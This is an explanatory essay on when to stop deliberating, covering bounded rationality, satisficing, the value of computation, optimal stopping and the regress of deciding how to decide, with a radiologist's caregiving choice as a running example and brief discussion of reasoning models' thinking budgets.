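# When to stop thinking about values: rational metareasoning and stopping rules in people and AI systems

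## Background: bounded rationality, satisficing and stopping rules

Deliberation about values is thinking about what is worth wanting or doing for its own sake. It takes time, so anyone who does it must at some point stop and act. A stopping rule is whatever determines when they stop. The thinker may have chosen the rule or acquired it through training, or circumstances may have imposed it. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have studied stopping rules in people since the mid-twentieth century. The subject now also includes AI systems that write out long reasoning before they answer.

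Suppose a fifty-year-old woman runs a hospital's radiology department. Her father, a widower, has had a stroke and can no longer live alone. She can give up her career to look after him, or keep working and pay others to do it. She already knows most of the facts, such as what a nursing home costs, what she would lose from her pension, and how her father feels about strangers in his house. But she does not know how much her presence as his daughter should count against work that she loves and that patients need.

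If she resolves to think until she is sure, she may never stop, and her rule doesn't account for what happens while she waits. Her father needs somebody on Monday, and until she decides, either someone else looks after him or nobody does, so she is already living with one of the answers while she thinks. Another month of thought might also leave her more doubtful, if it turned up something she had overlooked, such as her brother's likely resentment. And she can learn some of what she would need to know, such as whether full-time care would suit her, only by doing it.

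The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubted that ordinary decision theory applies to choices this big. In *Big Decisions* (2017) she compared it to Newtonian physics, which holds for middle-sized objects but breaks down for the very small and the very large. Oxford University Press (2021) gives an example of the small end on its blog, where a shopper facing a row of identical boxes of corn flakes has nothing to deliberate about and just picks one. The radiologist's choice is at the large end, with plenty to deliberate about and no obvious place to stop.

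### Bounded rationality and the turn to procedures

Bounded rationality is the study of how an agent with limited time, knowledge and computing power should think and choose. Herbert Simon introduced the phrase in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. He meant it to replace the perfectly rational "economic man" of the textbooks.

*Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon's (1978) Nobel lecture, sets out the heavy demands on the classical chooser. She must know every alternative, and know or be able to compute what will follow from each. She must also be certain how she will evaluate those consequences, now and in the future, and be able to compare them all on one consistent measure of utility, however different they are. The radiologist meets none of these demands. A faster brain might help her with the alternatives and the consequences,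 but it would not obviously make her certain of her evaluations or give her a single measure of utility.

The limits on computation alone are severe. Simon estimated in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that there are about 10<sup>24</sup> legal ways to play sixteen moves, eight by each player, from the middle of a chess game. By looking for a clearly good line of play instead of the best one, he could cut the number he examined to fewer than a hundred.

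In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses an analogy with physical action to argue that such limits affect what is rational, and not merely what is feasible. Nobody can be required to lift a five-ton boulder by hand, because nobody can. It might also be irrational to walk from Oxford to London when there is a train, even for someone able to do it, because the walk uses up time and energy. Likewise, Thorstad holds that people cannot be required to carry out reasoning that is beyond them, and that reasoning they are capable of may still take more time and energy than it is worth.

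In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon separated two meanings of rationality. Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the achievement of given goals under given conditions. His example is the cheapest diet that meets fixed nutritional requirements. Once the prices and requirements are specified, there is a single right answer, and it makes no difference how anyone finds it. Behaviour is procedurally rational "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation", so it is judged by the method used to reach it. A travelling salesman who wants the shortest route through a long list of cities could in principle find it by checking every route, but the number of routes soon exceeds what any computer can check. Simon saw no point in prescribing an answer that no practical procedure can find. The useful theory compares procedures for finding good routes with a reasonable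 amount of computation, and it has to include some account of when to stop looking.

Gustavo Barros thinks, in *Herbert A. Simon and the concept of rationality*, that procedural rationality summarizes Simon's position better than bounded rationality does, and that Simon used bounded rationality mainly to criticize the classical model.

Simon judged a choice by the deliberation that produced it. Thorstad, in *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn*, assesses the two separately, and one of his examples is a failure to stop. Gertrude, who is in charge of security at a large shop, has seventeen hours of video of a customer she suspects of stealing. After one hour she has extremely convincing evidence, but she watches the other sixteen anyway. Her belief that the customer steals is well supported, but continuing to watch wasted two working days.

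Thorstad's separation is the more useful one for studying when to stop, because the time and effort that thinking takes count against the thinking, not against the belief or preference it produces. It also allows for the opposite case, in which the radiologist could stop at a sensible moment, having thought as well as anyone could in the time, and still be wrong about what she should do.

### Satisficing and the aspiration level

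Satisficing, Simon's best-known procedure, has a built-in stopping rule. It means taking the first option that meets a preset standard, called the aspiration level, instead of searching for the best one.

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates it with someone booking a hotel room for a conference. She wants to pay less than $150, to stay within five miles of the venue, and to have at least three stars and a continental breakfast. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that passes on every count. The method is cheap and usually works. It also has three weaknesses:

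- It is sensitive only to a threshold. A room at $149 and a room at $1 both pass, and the satisficer has no reason to prefer the cheaper one.
- It ignores goods outside the standard. A hotel's rewards programme makes no difference to her, because she did not list it.
- It allows no trade-offs. She rejects a room without breakfast even if the saving would buy her the best breakfast in town.

So she may pass up an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and take a barely satisfactory one at the top of her price range. If she saw the two side by side, she would probably change her mind. Thorstad does not conclude that she was wrong to satisfice, since the right method can still sometimes give a bad result.

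These weaknesses matter more when the radiologist satisfices. Suppose she looks for an arrangement in which her father is safe, she works at least three days a week and the money lasts, and she accepts the first one that qualifies. If it never occurred to her that these might be the last good years in which to know her father, her standard won't include that consideration, and it cannot affect her choice. A hotel guest who forgets a rewards programme loses a few dollars, but the radiologist is deliberating in large part to find the goods she left off her list.

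In his 1955 paper, Simon uses the example of a man selling a house to show how an aspiration level can be set. Each day the seller sets an acceptance price. He takes the best offer above it, or waits until the next day if there is none. If he knows the probabilities of future offers, he can calculate the best price for each day by working backwards from the last. The best price equals the amount he can expect to get if he does not sell that day and sets his prices optimally from then on.

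Suppose the seller gets one offer each day, equally likely to be $14,000, $15,000 or $16,000, and must take whatever comes on the last day. The last day's offer is worth $15,000 on average, so on the day before he should accept only $16,000. With two days still to follow, waiting is worth about $15,333, because he has a one-in-three chance of getting $16,000 the next day and otherwise expects $15,000 on the last. His best acceptance price therefore falls from about $15,333 to $15,000 as the deadline approaches.

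Simon pointed out that this requires the seller to have virtually complete information about the offers he might receive on every later day. A real seller starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it as offers come in, without calculating any probabilities. Simon expected aspiration levels in general to behave like this, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce. Lowering the standard helps ensure that the search ends. He added that a more persistent searcher relies less on lowering the standard and more on looking for further options.

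How well satisficing compares with optimizing depends on how much the chooser knows. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, review more than sixty years of research and find that under risk, where the probabilities are known, satisficing is typically inferior to optimizing. They treat uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown, as a separate class of situation with its own research tradition, and the radiologist's choice belongs to that class.

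### Means and ends

The hotel guest and the house seller know that they want a decent room and a good price, and they deliberate about how to get them. Deliberation about values concerns the goals themselves, which most of the theory above does not address. Simon's definition of substantive rationality takes goals as given. In a 1983 book, quoted in Boris Smus's reading notes, Simon called reason "wholly instrumental", meaning that people can use it to work out how to reach a goal but not which goal to pursue.

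Others think people can also reason about their purposes. *A Critique of Instrumental Reason in Economics* takes up the philosopher Max Horkheimer's contrast between reasoning about the means to purposes that one more or less takes for granted and reflecting on the purposes themselves to work out what one ought to prefer. The radiologist does the first when she compares nursing home fees and the second when she asks what she owes her father.

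Deliberation often mixes questions about means with questions about ends, as one of Simon's own examples shows. As a young man he studied the public playgrounds of Milwaukee, which the school board and the public works department ran jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree about the aims of the programme, yet they quarrelled constantly over how to divide the money between upkeep and play supervision. One saw a playground as a green oasis in a grey city, while the other saw it as a place where children played together with adult guidance. Their quarrel over money was therefore at least partly a disagreement about what playgrounds are for.

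In the 1955 paper, Simon also concedes that people comparing jobs look at salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige, which may have no common denominator. He adds that a creature does not know how well it likes cheese until it has tried some, so acting can change the scale on which it measures results. An Oxford University Press blog post about becoming a parent describes a harder version of this second problem. Parenthood may change what a person values, and then it is unclear whether her present values or her later ones should settle the matter.

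A theory of stopping can still cover ends. In the Brains Blog post *Inquiry under bounds* (2024), Thorstad points out that preferences, intentions and plans, like beliefs, come from inquiry that takes time and effort, and he wants practical philosophy to pay more attention to that inquiry. In *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024), he distinguishes the procedural question of how a person should determine what to prefer from the question of what she should prefer. The procedural question makes sense for the radiologist, but it is harder to answer for her than for the hotel guest. The guest can check her room against her wishes on arrival and learn whether she stopped looking too soon, whereas the radiologist's wishes are among the things she is trying to decide.

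### What brings deliberation to an end

The AI systems discussed here are language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They read and write in tokens, units about the size of a short word or part of one, and normally produce them one at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps make up its reasoning trace, which can run from a few words to many thousands of tokens. Each new token takes another round of computation that can draw on everything the model has written so far, so a longer trace puts more computation into the problem. It also costs more and takes longer. A thinking budget is an externally set limit or target for how many tokens the model may use for its reasoning trace. The trace is not necessarily a full record of the computation behind the answer.

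In people and in these models, deliberation can end in at least four ways.

A deadline ends deliberation at a set time, however far it has progressed. The radiologist's hospital may want an answer by Friday. If she knows that in advance, she can plan for it by taking the largest questions first and leaving the paperwork. If the deadline arrives without warning, she has to stop wherever she is.

Mental fatigue is a decline in the willingness or ability to think hard after long mental work. Unlike a deadline, it doesn't come at a fixed time, and sleep can reverse it. It can also make thinking worse well before the person stops. For example, someone weighing a decision late in the evening may only be repeating what she thought at nine. A reasoning model has no obvious equivalent. Its answers may get worse as a trace grows very long, but that would need a different explanation, since the model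 has no body to tire.

An outside limit on computation caps the amount of thinking instead of the time. The simplest example is a thinking budget. As with a deadline, someone else can impose it without checking how the reasoning is going, but a model on faster hardware uses up the same budget in fewer seconds. Software can cut the trace off at a certain length and make the model answer from what it has, or the model can receive the budget as an instruction and try to keep within it.

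Last, deliberation can end because the thinker judges that it has done enough, or because training has left it with a tendency to stop there. A person may stop because of a considered judgment, which is a form of metareasoning, or reasoning about what to think about, how, and for how long. Theorists assess such judgments using the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the final choice from one more step of thought, minus the value of the time and other resources that step uses. In a reasoning model the nearest counterpart is learned stopping, a trained tendency to end its own reasoning at a certain point. At each step the model assigns probabilities, shaped by training, to the possible next tokens, and at some step it produces a token that ends the reasoning trace and begins the answer. The fact that the model stopped does not show whether anything in it amounts to a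 judgment that further thought would not be worthwhile.

People have the same problem with themselves. Suppose the radiologist puts down her list late on Sunday night, says she has thought about it enough, and decides to stay at the hospital. She may have judged correctly that another week would change nothing. But she was also tired, and her father needed somebody in the morning, and either could have made her stop.

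## Formal theory: when another step of thought is worth its cost

When the radiologist put down her list on Sunday night, she was predicting that another week of thought would change nothing. Since the 1950s, statisticians and computer scientists have worked out how to make such predictions with numbers. They treat thinking as an action that takes time and may lead to a better choice, so a person or a program can weigh the possible improvement against the time before starting.

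The theory is easiest to follow when the goals are settled. Suppose the radiologist has decided to keep working and only has to pick a nursing home. She knows what would make a home good for her father, and she has a pile of inspection reports she hasn't read closely.

### From Good to Russell and Wefald

The British statistician I. J. Good distinguished two types of rationality in 1952. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) describes type I rationality as reasoning that obeys the axioms of decision theory regardless of the resources it uses, and type II rationality as behaviour that takes those resources into account. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) quotes Good's 1971 definition of type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". The expected utility of a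 choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A type I radiologist would read every page of every report as long as any page might matter, while a type II radiologist would stop once further reading was no longer worth the time.

Good's definition sets an aim, but it doesn't show how to judge a particular step of thought. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) reports that J. E. Matheson and Good each independently proposed a method for this in 1968. Matheson borrowed his from information value theory, in which an analyst works out what a test result would be worth to a decision maker before she pays for the test. A computation brings in no new facts from outside, but a person doesn't know its result until she does it, so she can value it in the same way as a test. Good wanted to use the method to control the search in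 a chess program.

Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, first presented in 1987, applied the idea to more urgent problems in medical computing. He divided the value of running a program into two parts: the benefit of better information about the case, such as a more accurate diagnosis, and the burden of getting it, such as the doctor's wait or her difficulty in understanding the program's reasons. He concluded that when delay does enough harm, a rough method can be worth more than a complete analysis, even if everyone knows its answer will be less accurate. In the 1989 paper with Cooper and Heckerman, he used the term "expected value of computation" for the net change in value from further computing.

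Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same reasoning to games in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), which treated each step of a game program's search as a decision of the same kind as a move on the board. Their 1991 book, *Do the Right Thing*, set out a general theory. According to Liu's summary in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (1999), the book's ideal rule is to keep carrying out whichever computation has the highest value until every remaining one has a negative value, and then take the action that currently looks best.

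### The value of one more step

Written out in full, the value of computation (VOC) for a step of thought s is the expected value of the best option after the step, minus the value of the best option now, minus the cost of the step:

VOC(s) = E[max<sub>a</sub> U<sub>s</sub>(a)] − max<sub>a</sub> U(a) − C(s)

U(a) is the current estimate of option a's value, U<sub>s</sub>(a) is the estimate after step s, and C(s) is the cost of that step. "Max" is the highest estimate among the options. E is the average over the step's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

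Suppose the radiologist thinks that home A is worth 60 and home B is worth 50, on some scale of how well her father would do there. She could spend an hour thinking harder about B with its reports in front of her. She gives a probability of 0.2 to finding that B is worth 80, and 0.8 to finding that it is worth 42.5. In the first case she will switch to B, and in the second she will stay with A, which is still worth 60. So the expected value of her choice after the hour is

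0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 60 = 64

Without the hour, she would choose A and get 60. The benefit of the hour is therefore 4, and spending it is worthwhile only if she gives up less than 4 on the same scale.

Four times out of five, she will pick the same home she would have picked without the hour of thought, and she may feel she wasted an evening. The hour can still have been worthwhile, because one time in five she gains 20.

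The two possible findings about B must average to her current estimate of 50 (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 42.5). If she expected the hour to raise her estimate on average, she would have reason to raise it now. The gain comes entirely from being able to choose after seeing the result.

Thinking that cannot change her choice is therefore worth nothing, and she loses by doing it if it has any cost. Suppose the hour could show only that B is worth 58 or 42, with equal chances. She would know more about B, but she would choose A either way, and the expected value of her choice would still be 60. Similarly, if an hour spent on A, the leading option, could show only that it is worth 68 or 52, she would still choose A and could skip the hour. But if the hour might show that A is worth 80 or 40, with equal chances, she would switch to B after the bad result. The expected value of her choice would then be 65,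 so the hour would be worth 5 before subtracting its cost.

She can therefore be very uncertain and still have no reason to think further. Horvitz and colleagues illustrate the theory with a program that advises doctors treating a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. The patient may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure. If the doctors put her on a ventilator needlessly, weaning her off it could take a long time and expose her to pneumonia. If they don't and she is in respiratory failure, she is at high risk of cardiac arrest. The values of these outcomes determine a threshold probability of respiratory failure, p*, above which the doctors should use the ventilator.

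Suppose p* is 0.3 and the program's current estimate is 0.6. If further computing could only move the estimate to between 0.4 and 0.8, the ventilator would be the better choice whatever the result. The program should recommend it at once, even though it is still far from certain that she is in failure.

Delay also changes the threshold, p*. If L is the harm of ventilating her needlessly and G is the benefit of ventilating her when she needs it, then p* = L / (L + G). With L at 3 and G at 7, p* is 0.3. If the program takes so long that G falls to 3, p* rises to 0.5. An estimate of 0.4 would have justified the ventilator at the start but no longer does.

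### Thinking that can stop at any time

Many computer programs give no answer until they finish, so stopping them early wastes all their work. The ventilator program needs a method that has a usable answer whenever it stops. Computer scientists call this an anytime algorithm, or in Horvitz's term a flexible one. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, list the properties it should have. Any amount of computing should yield a result of some value, and more computing should improve it. A small cut in computing time should do only limited damage to the result. With enough time, the result should approach the ideal answer. One of their examples is a method that calculates upper and lower limits on a probability and then narrows the gap between them.

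With an algorithm like this, the best time to stop is the moment when the gain from another second has fallen to the cost of another second. Horvitz and Breese work through a case in which the value of the result after t seconds is 1 − e<sup>−kt</sup>. It rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1, and k determines how quickly. If each second of delay costs c, the ideal time to compute is

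t* = −ln(c / k) / k

With k at 0.1 and the cost of delay, c, at 0.04, the program should run for 9.16 seconds. When Horvitz and Breese double c to 0.08, the ideal time falls to 2.23 seconds, and the net value of computing falls from 0.23 to 0.02. If c is 0.1 or more, the program isn't worth starting.

Under this formula, each halving of the penalty for delay lengthens the ideal thinking time by the same 6.93 seconds, because the later seconds add so little. Horvitz and Breese also consider a case in which improvement tails off more slowly, so that the shortfall from a perfect answer is inversely proportional to the time spent. In that case, halving the penalty makes the ideal time about 41 per cent longer, however long it already was. The ideal time therefore depends on how fast the answer is improving as well as on the penalty for delay.

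### Looking one step ahead

The nursing home calculation assumed that the radiologist would think for one hour and then choose. But after the first hour, she might decide to think for another. To value the first hour properly, she would have to consider everything she might do afterwards, which could take longer than reading the reports.

Liu describes two simplifications that Russell and Wefald used to avoid this. The thinker considers only single steps, not sequences of them, and values each as if she would act immediately afterwards. If no single step is worth the time and effort on that basis, she stops. This one-step rule is easy to apply, and Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) note in *Learning to select computations* that it is optimal when thought has diminishing returns, meaning each step improves the decision less than the one before.

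It can fail badly when two steps are useful only together. Suppose A is again worth 60. B is worth 80 if a close reading shows that both its staffing record and its stroke care are good, and 40 otherwise. Each has an even chance of being good, independently of the other, so B is worth 50 on average. The radiologist can check each one at a cost of 1.

If she checks staffing and it is poor, B is worth 40 and she chooses A. If staffing is good, B's expected value rises to 60, the same as A's. Either way, her best option has an expected value of 60, so the check appears to be worth nothing, and under the one-step rule she stops without checking anything. Checking both would raise the expected value of her best choice to 65, because there is a one-in-four chance that B turns out to be worth 80.

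She can do better than committing to both checks by looking at staffing first and going on to stroke care only if staffing is good. On average, she then makes one and a half checks and has a net gain of 3.5, whereas the one-step rule would have gained her nothing.

Callaway and colleagues describe an emergency manager in a similar position. She is deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado, using computer simulations that give noisy estimates of the damage. Failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits would be very harmful. One reassuring simulation may not be enough to justify leaving a city's people where they are, but two or more might be. If she judges each simulation as though it were the last, she may never run any and so evacuate cities unnecessarily.

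Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule can err only by stopping too early. Whenever the one-step value is positive, the best possible policy also takes another step. A negative value does not always justify stopping, but they show that it does if the rule would also favour stopping in every position that further thought could lead to.

Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, use a version of the rule for planners that have to keep acting while the world changes, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. They point out that the rule ignores later chances to improve the plan, but their program recalculates at every moment, so it can still resume thinking later. It performed well in their experiments. Recalculating does not help the radiologist with her two checks, because she never makes the first one and so her position never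 changes.

Even so, the rule can work well in games. Russell and Wefald showed that its assumption does not hold in general, but they also used the rule in a program for the board game Othello. The program soundly beat a standard search method that judged positions in the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

### Thinking as a sequence of choices

The fuller treatment drops the pretence that each step is the last. Hay and colleagues model deliberation as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of choices in which each choice leads, with certain probabilities, to a new position. Here the position is everything the thinker has worked out so far. At each point she can carry out one of the available computations or stop. A computation costs c and moves her to a new position. Stopping earns her the estimated value of whichever option then looks best.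 A policy tells her what to do in every position she might reach, and its value is

E[value of the best option when she stops − c × N]

where N is the number of computations she carries out. The radiologist's plan to check staffing, and then stroke care only if staffing is good, is a policy in this sense. Nobody could describe it by giving a single length of time.

A sensible thinker can end up spending more on a decision than the decision is worth, as an example from Hay and colleagues shows. One option succeeds half the time. The other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability, and the thinker can simulate it as often as she likes for a small fee each time. Whether she should continue depends only on the difference between the number of simulated successes and failures. If the fee is low enough, she should continue whenever the two counts are equal or one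 apart. They can stay that close for any number of simulations, so her total fees can exceed what the decision is worth.

After a hundred simulations the counts may be level, leaving her exactly where she began but a hundred fees poorer. She cannot get the fees back by stopping, so if it was worth simulating at the beginning, it is worth simulating now. There is therefore no number of simulations after which she ought to give up. By the same reasoning, the radiologist's long weeks of thought are a reason to stop only if she has learned something from them about what the next week would bring.

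Longer runs like this are rarer, and Hay and colleagues prove a limit on the average length. Under the best policy, the expected number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. The value of perfect information is the thinker's average gain from learning at once exactly what each option is worth. In the example, knowing the second option's true success rate would raise the chance of success by about 0.083. At a cost of 0.001 per simulation, she should therefore expect to run no more than 83 simulations.

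Sometimes the number of simulations also has a firm maximum. If the unknown success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, each simulation tends to shift the estimate less than earlier ones did. The best policy then never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the cost of each simulation. At a cost of 0.001, the maximum is 247.

The sequential model also shows that what is worth thinking about depends on the fallback. In another of Hay and colleagues' examples, one option is worth either −1.5 or 1.5 and a second is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, with equal chances for each value. A third option has a known value. For 0.2 each, the thinker can find out exactly what the first or second is worth. She should investigate the first when the known option is worth 0, but the second when it is worth 1, even though neither uncertain option has changed. The better fallback makes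 it useful to learn that the second option is bad, because she can then take the known option instead.

Solving these models exactly is usually impractical, and the effort of solving them must also be counted, which leads to a regress of its own. Researchers therefore look for approximations that account for more than one step of computation. Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy, which can plan any number of computations but only about one option at a time. A radiologist using this policy would find the right plan for home B. In a test with 25 options of unknown quality, the blinkered policy did significantly better than all the others they tried. The one-step rule soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice, so it improved little when simulations took less effort.

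Callaway and colleagues trained a program to estimate the value of computation from the one-step value, the value of perfect information and the cost. Before costs, the true value of further thinking should lie between the one-step value and the value of perfect information. In their simplest task, the program had to predict one of two outcomes, such as whether a share price would rise or fall. It could first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, at a cost. The learned policy never fell more than about 5 per cent short of the best possible one. It beat the one-step rule by an average of 20 per cent in cases where the best policy called for more than one piece of evidence.

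They also analysed which quantities best predicted the true value of another piece of evidence. When each piece cost 0.1, the one-step value predicted it perfectly, and the value of perfect information added nothing. When each piece cost 0.001, the value of perfect information was the more important predictor. A thinker for whom only one more step is worth its cost loses little by ignoring later steps, but as the cost falls, she has to consider where a long line of thought might lead.

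In a second task, Callaway and colleagues compared several policies for choosing among two to five options. Each computation subtracted between 0.0001 and 0.1 from the score. The best policy scored 0.66 on average, the one-step rule scored 0.60, and a policy of always thinking for as long as possible scored 0.20. Over that range, stopping too early was a much smaller mistake than always thinking for as long as possible. The result would be different if every computation had subtracted only 0.0001.

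Psychologists have used the same kind of model to explain when people stop. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a 2024 model by Callaway and others of a person trying to remember something, such as a name. Her feeling of knowing, the sense that the name is on the tip of her tongue, is evidence of whether further searching will succeed, so she can give up early on names she is unlikely to recall and persist with the others.

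### Satisficing as optimal stopping

If looking at options takes time or other resources, satisficing can be the best policy. Russell and Subramanian mention that one can calculate the optimal aspiration level for certain problems, and a simple search problem shows how.

Suppose the radiologist can look at as many nursing homes as she likes, one at a time. Their values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and seeing one doesn't help her predict the next. Each look subtracts c from the value she ends up with. She can go back to any home she saw earlier, which theorists call recall.

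Let x be the value of the best home she has seen so far. The next home will improve on it only if it is worth more than x, which has a probability of (100 − x)/100. If it is better, its value will on average lie halfway between x and 100, an improvement of (100 − x)/2. Multiplying the two gives the expected gain from one more look:

(100 − x)<sup>2</sup> / 200

The gain shrinks as x rises. She should therefore keep looking until she finds a home worth at least z, where z is the value at which the gain from another look just equals its cost:

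(100 − z)<sup>2</sup> / 200 = c

This is the one-step rule, and here it is exactly right. With recall, the best home she has seen can never get worse, so once stopping is right under the rule, it would be right in every later position too. Hay and colleagues proved that stopping is best under these conditions. The optimal policy is therefore to take the first home that reaches a preset standard.

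The equation gives z = 100 − √(200c). From that one can also work out the average length and result of the search:

| Cost of a look | Aspiration level z | Average number of looks | Average value of the home she takes | Average total cost of looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 5 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 98 | 50 | 99 | 1 |

In each row, the value of the home minus the cost of looking equals z. So the aspiration level is what the whole search is worth to her, and she should turn down anything worth less. Unlike the acceptance price of Simon's house seller, her aspiration level never falls, because she has no deadline and never runs out of homes.

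If the cost of a look falls from 2 to 0.02, she should raise her standard, z, from 80 to 98. She will look at ten times as many homes, but her total search cost will be a tenth of what it was. The extra searching brings a small improvement, raising the average value of the home she accepts from 90 to 99. A satisficer should therefore be more demanding when thinking takes less effort, but as long as each look has some cost, z stays below 100 and she should eventually stop. If looking cost nothing, z would be 100, and she would keep looking for a perfect home that she would almost certainly never find.

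The derivation only partly supports satisficing. The radiologist needs to know how the values of homes are distributed, which is close to the complete information that Simon thought real sellers lack. She must also assign each home a single number, so the result does not apply to a checklist like the hotel guest's.

### What the calculations assume

All of these results depend on a fixed measure of value. To say that an hour of thought raises the expected value of her choice from 60 to 64, the radiologist must use the same scale before and after the hour, and she must be able to value the hour on that scale too. Horvitz worked with expert physicians to learn how they valued speed against accuracy and other qualities of a program's advice. Researchers who train language models can get a measure from an answer key. Oh and Gobet describe a 2024 method in which De Sabbata and colleagues reward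 a model for how much its written reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token. There is no answer key for what a daughter owes her father, and thinking about it may change the scale, which is a difficulty for the philosophical argument about weighing such thought against the time it takes.

The thinker must also know what a step costs. Hay and colleagues use a fixed cost for every step, which they acknowledge is a simplification, and they had to find a workable figure by experiment when they applied their method to the board game Go. Their program stopped thinking about a move when the value of another simulation fell below a set threshold, and it saved the unused simulations for later moves. The cost of a simulation was therefore whatever it could have achieved later in the game. With the right threshold and 10,000 simulations a move, the program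 won 64 per cent of its games on a small board against a version using a standard method. The advantage was largest with a moderate number of simulations, because stopping early led to poor moves when there were too few, and the saved simulations added little when there were very many.

It is harder to estimate what the radiologist loses by thinking longer. She might lose only some sleep by reading for an evening, or another family might take her father's place in home B while she reads. Lin and colleagues include such possibilities in their model by treating a pause for thought as an action during which the world can change. While the rover pauses, for example, the sandstorm may get closer.

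Finally, the calculations assume that estimates get better on average with more thought. This is guaranteed for a thinker who weighs each finding correctly. Leaving aside the time it takes, another step of thought never has a negative expected value for her, because she can keep her original choice if nothing better turns up. Horvitz and Breese also include steady improvement among the properties they want in an anytime algorithm. But real thinkers can reason themselves into a mistake. Suppose that in the one case in five where the radiologist's hour convinces her that home B is worth 80, a glossy report has misled her and B is still worth only 50. She gives up a home worth 60 for one worth 50. Leaving aside the time spent, she would value the hour at 4, but on average it makes her choice worse by 2.

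## Philosophical argument: the regress of deciding how long to decide

The radiologist can estimate whether another hour with the inspection reports is worth the time, but making the estimate also takes time. She could ask whether the estimate is worth making, and then whether that question is worth asking. If she can stop rationally only after reasoning about whether to stop, she must also reason about when to stop that reasoning, and so on, so it seems she can never stop rationally. Philosophers and economists call this the regress problem.

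### How the regress arises

Thorstad sets out the problem with someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. At its simplest, she has to pick a number of dollars, a problem he calls D<sub>0</sub>. But she doesn't have to pick straight away. She could first build a spreadsheet, say, or see an adviser, and a fuller description of her problem would include those options too. Each description in the series adds to the one before:

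| Problem | What the saver can choose |
|---|---|
| D<sub>0</sub> | An amount to save |
| D<sub>1</sub> | Also a way of working out the amount, such as a spreadsheet or an adviser |
| D<sub>2</sub> | Also a way of choosing between the spreadsheet and the adviser |
| D<sub>3</sub> | Also a way of choosing how to make that choice |

She need not have any of these descriptions of what she could do in mind, but they still raise two worries. Every description in the series leaves out something she could do, so there may be no complete description of her decision. Even if theorists can define a complete one by including every level, it may contain no rational choice.

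In daily life, people do stop deliberating. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin sees the task as explaining what makes it rational to stop at some finite point. Thorstad adds that the explanation must describe a problem that someone with limited time and ability could face.

### Including every level

*How to Decide How to Decide How to*, by the economist Lipman (1991), begins with a puzzle from the statistician Leonard Savage. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if computing it cost more than the prize.

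In Lipman's example, a man is given a 500-digit number and can take either $100 or a bet that pays $200 if the number is not prime and nothing if it is. He has all the information he needs, but he doesn't know what it implies. He could try to test the number on a calculator. If he is unsure whether the calculator can do it, he could buy a book of algorithms, but he may be unsure about the book too.

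Lipman asks whether some set of options already includes every way of reducing the man's uncertainty about the options in it. Such a set is a fixed point, because considering ways to think about its members adds no new options. Going through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on does not generally produce one. For example, a plan to do one computation that first becomes possible at level 1, then one that first becomes possible at level 2, and so on without end, belongs to no finite level, so combining all the finite levels still leaves it out. But mathematicians can continue a sequence past all the finite numbers, and Lipman proves that if the levels continue far enough, they always reach a fixed point, provided that no single computation reveals too much at once.

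A deadline can make the construction simpler. The ordinary sequence is enough if the deadline limits the number of steps, and each step has finitely many possible results and uses finitely many levels of uncertainty.

The theorist uses this sequence of levels to build a model that includes everything the man believes he could do. The man doesn't have to think through the levels himself, and Lipman assumes that the man does whatever looks best to him. The model answers the worry that no complete description exists, but it only partly answers the worry about rational choice, because an infinite set of options may not have a best member.

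It also sets a low standard for stopping, because Lipman takes people's perceptions as given, however mistaken. If stopping on Sunday night looks best to the radiologist, she has chosen optimally in his sense, even if it looks best only because she is tired. His proof also does not show how to work out the set of options for a real person.

### When the regress does not settle

In 1949, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle rejected the view that an action is intelligent only if intelligent planning came before it, because that planning would need planning of its own, and so on. He thought an infinite regress was enough to refute a theory. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, disagrees that this is always so. Game theorists, for example, assume that each player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, and so on forever, but they can restate this assumption without mentioning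 infinity. Mongin considers a regress of decisions harmless if the recommendation stays the same from some level upwards.

Mongin then describes a regress that never settles on one rule. A firm's most profitable output depends on the wage rate. Suppose its best rule is to make 100 units when wages are low and 60 when they are high. The firm pays programmers to work this out, at the same wage rate as its other workers, so it should look for the rule that is best after subtracting their pay. He assumes that a rule costs more if it includes more distinct decisions. When wages are low, the rule "always make 100" leads to the same output as the original rule and costs less. When wages are high, "always make 60" is better for the same reason. But the firm now needs a rule for choosing between these two rules. That rule also has two possible results, so a cheaper rule displaces it at the next level,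 and the same thing happens at every level after that.

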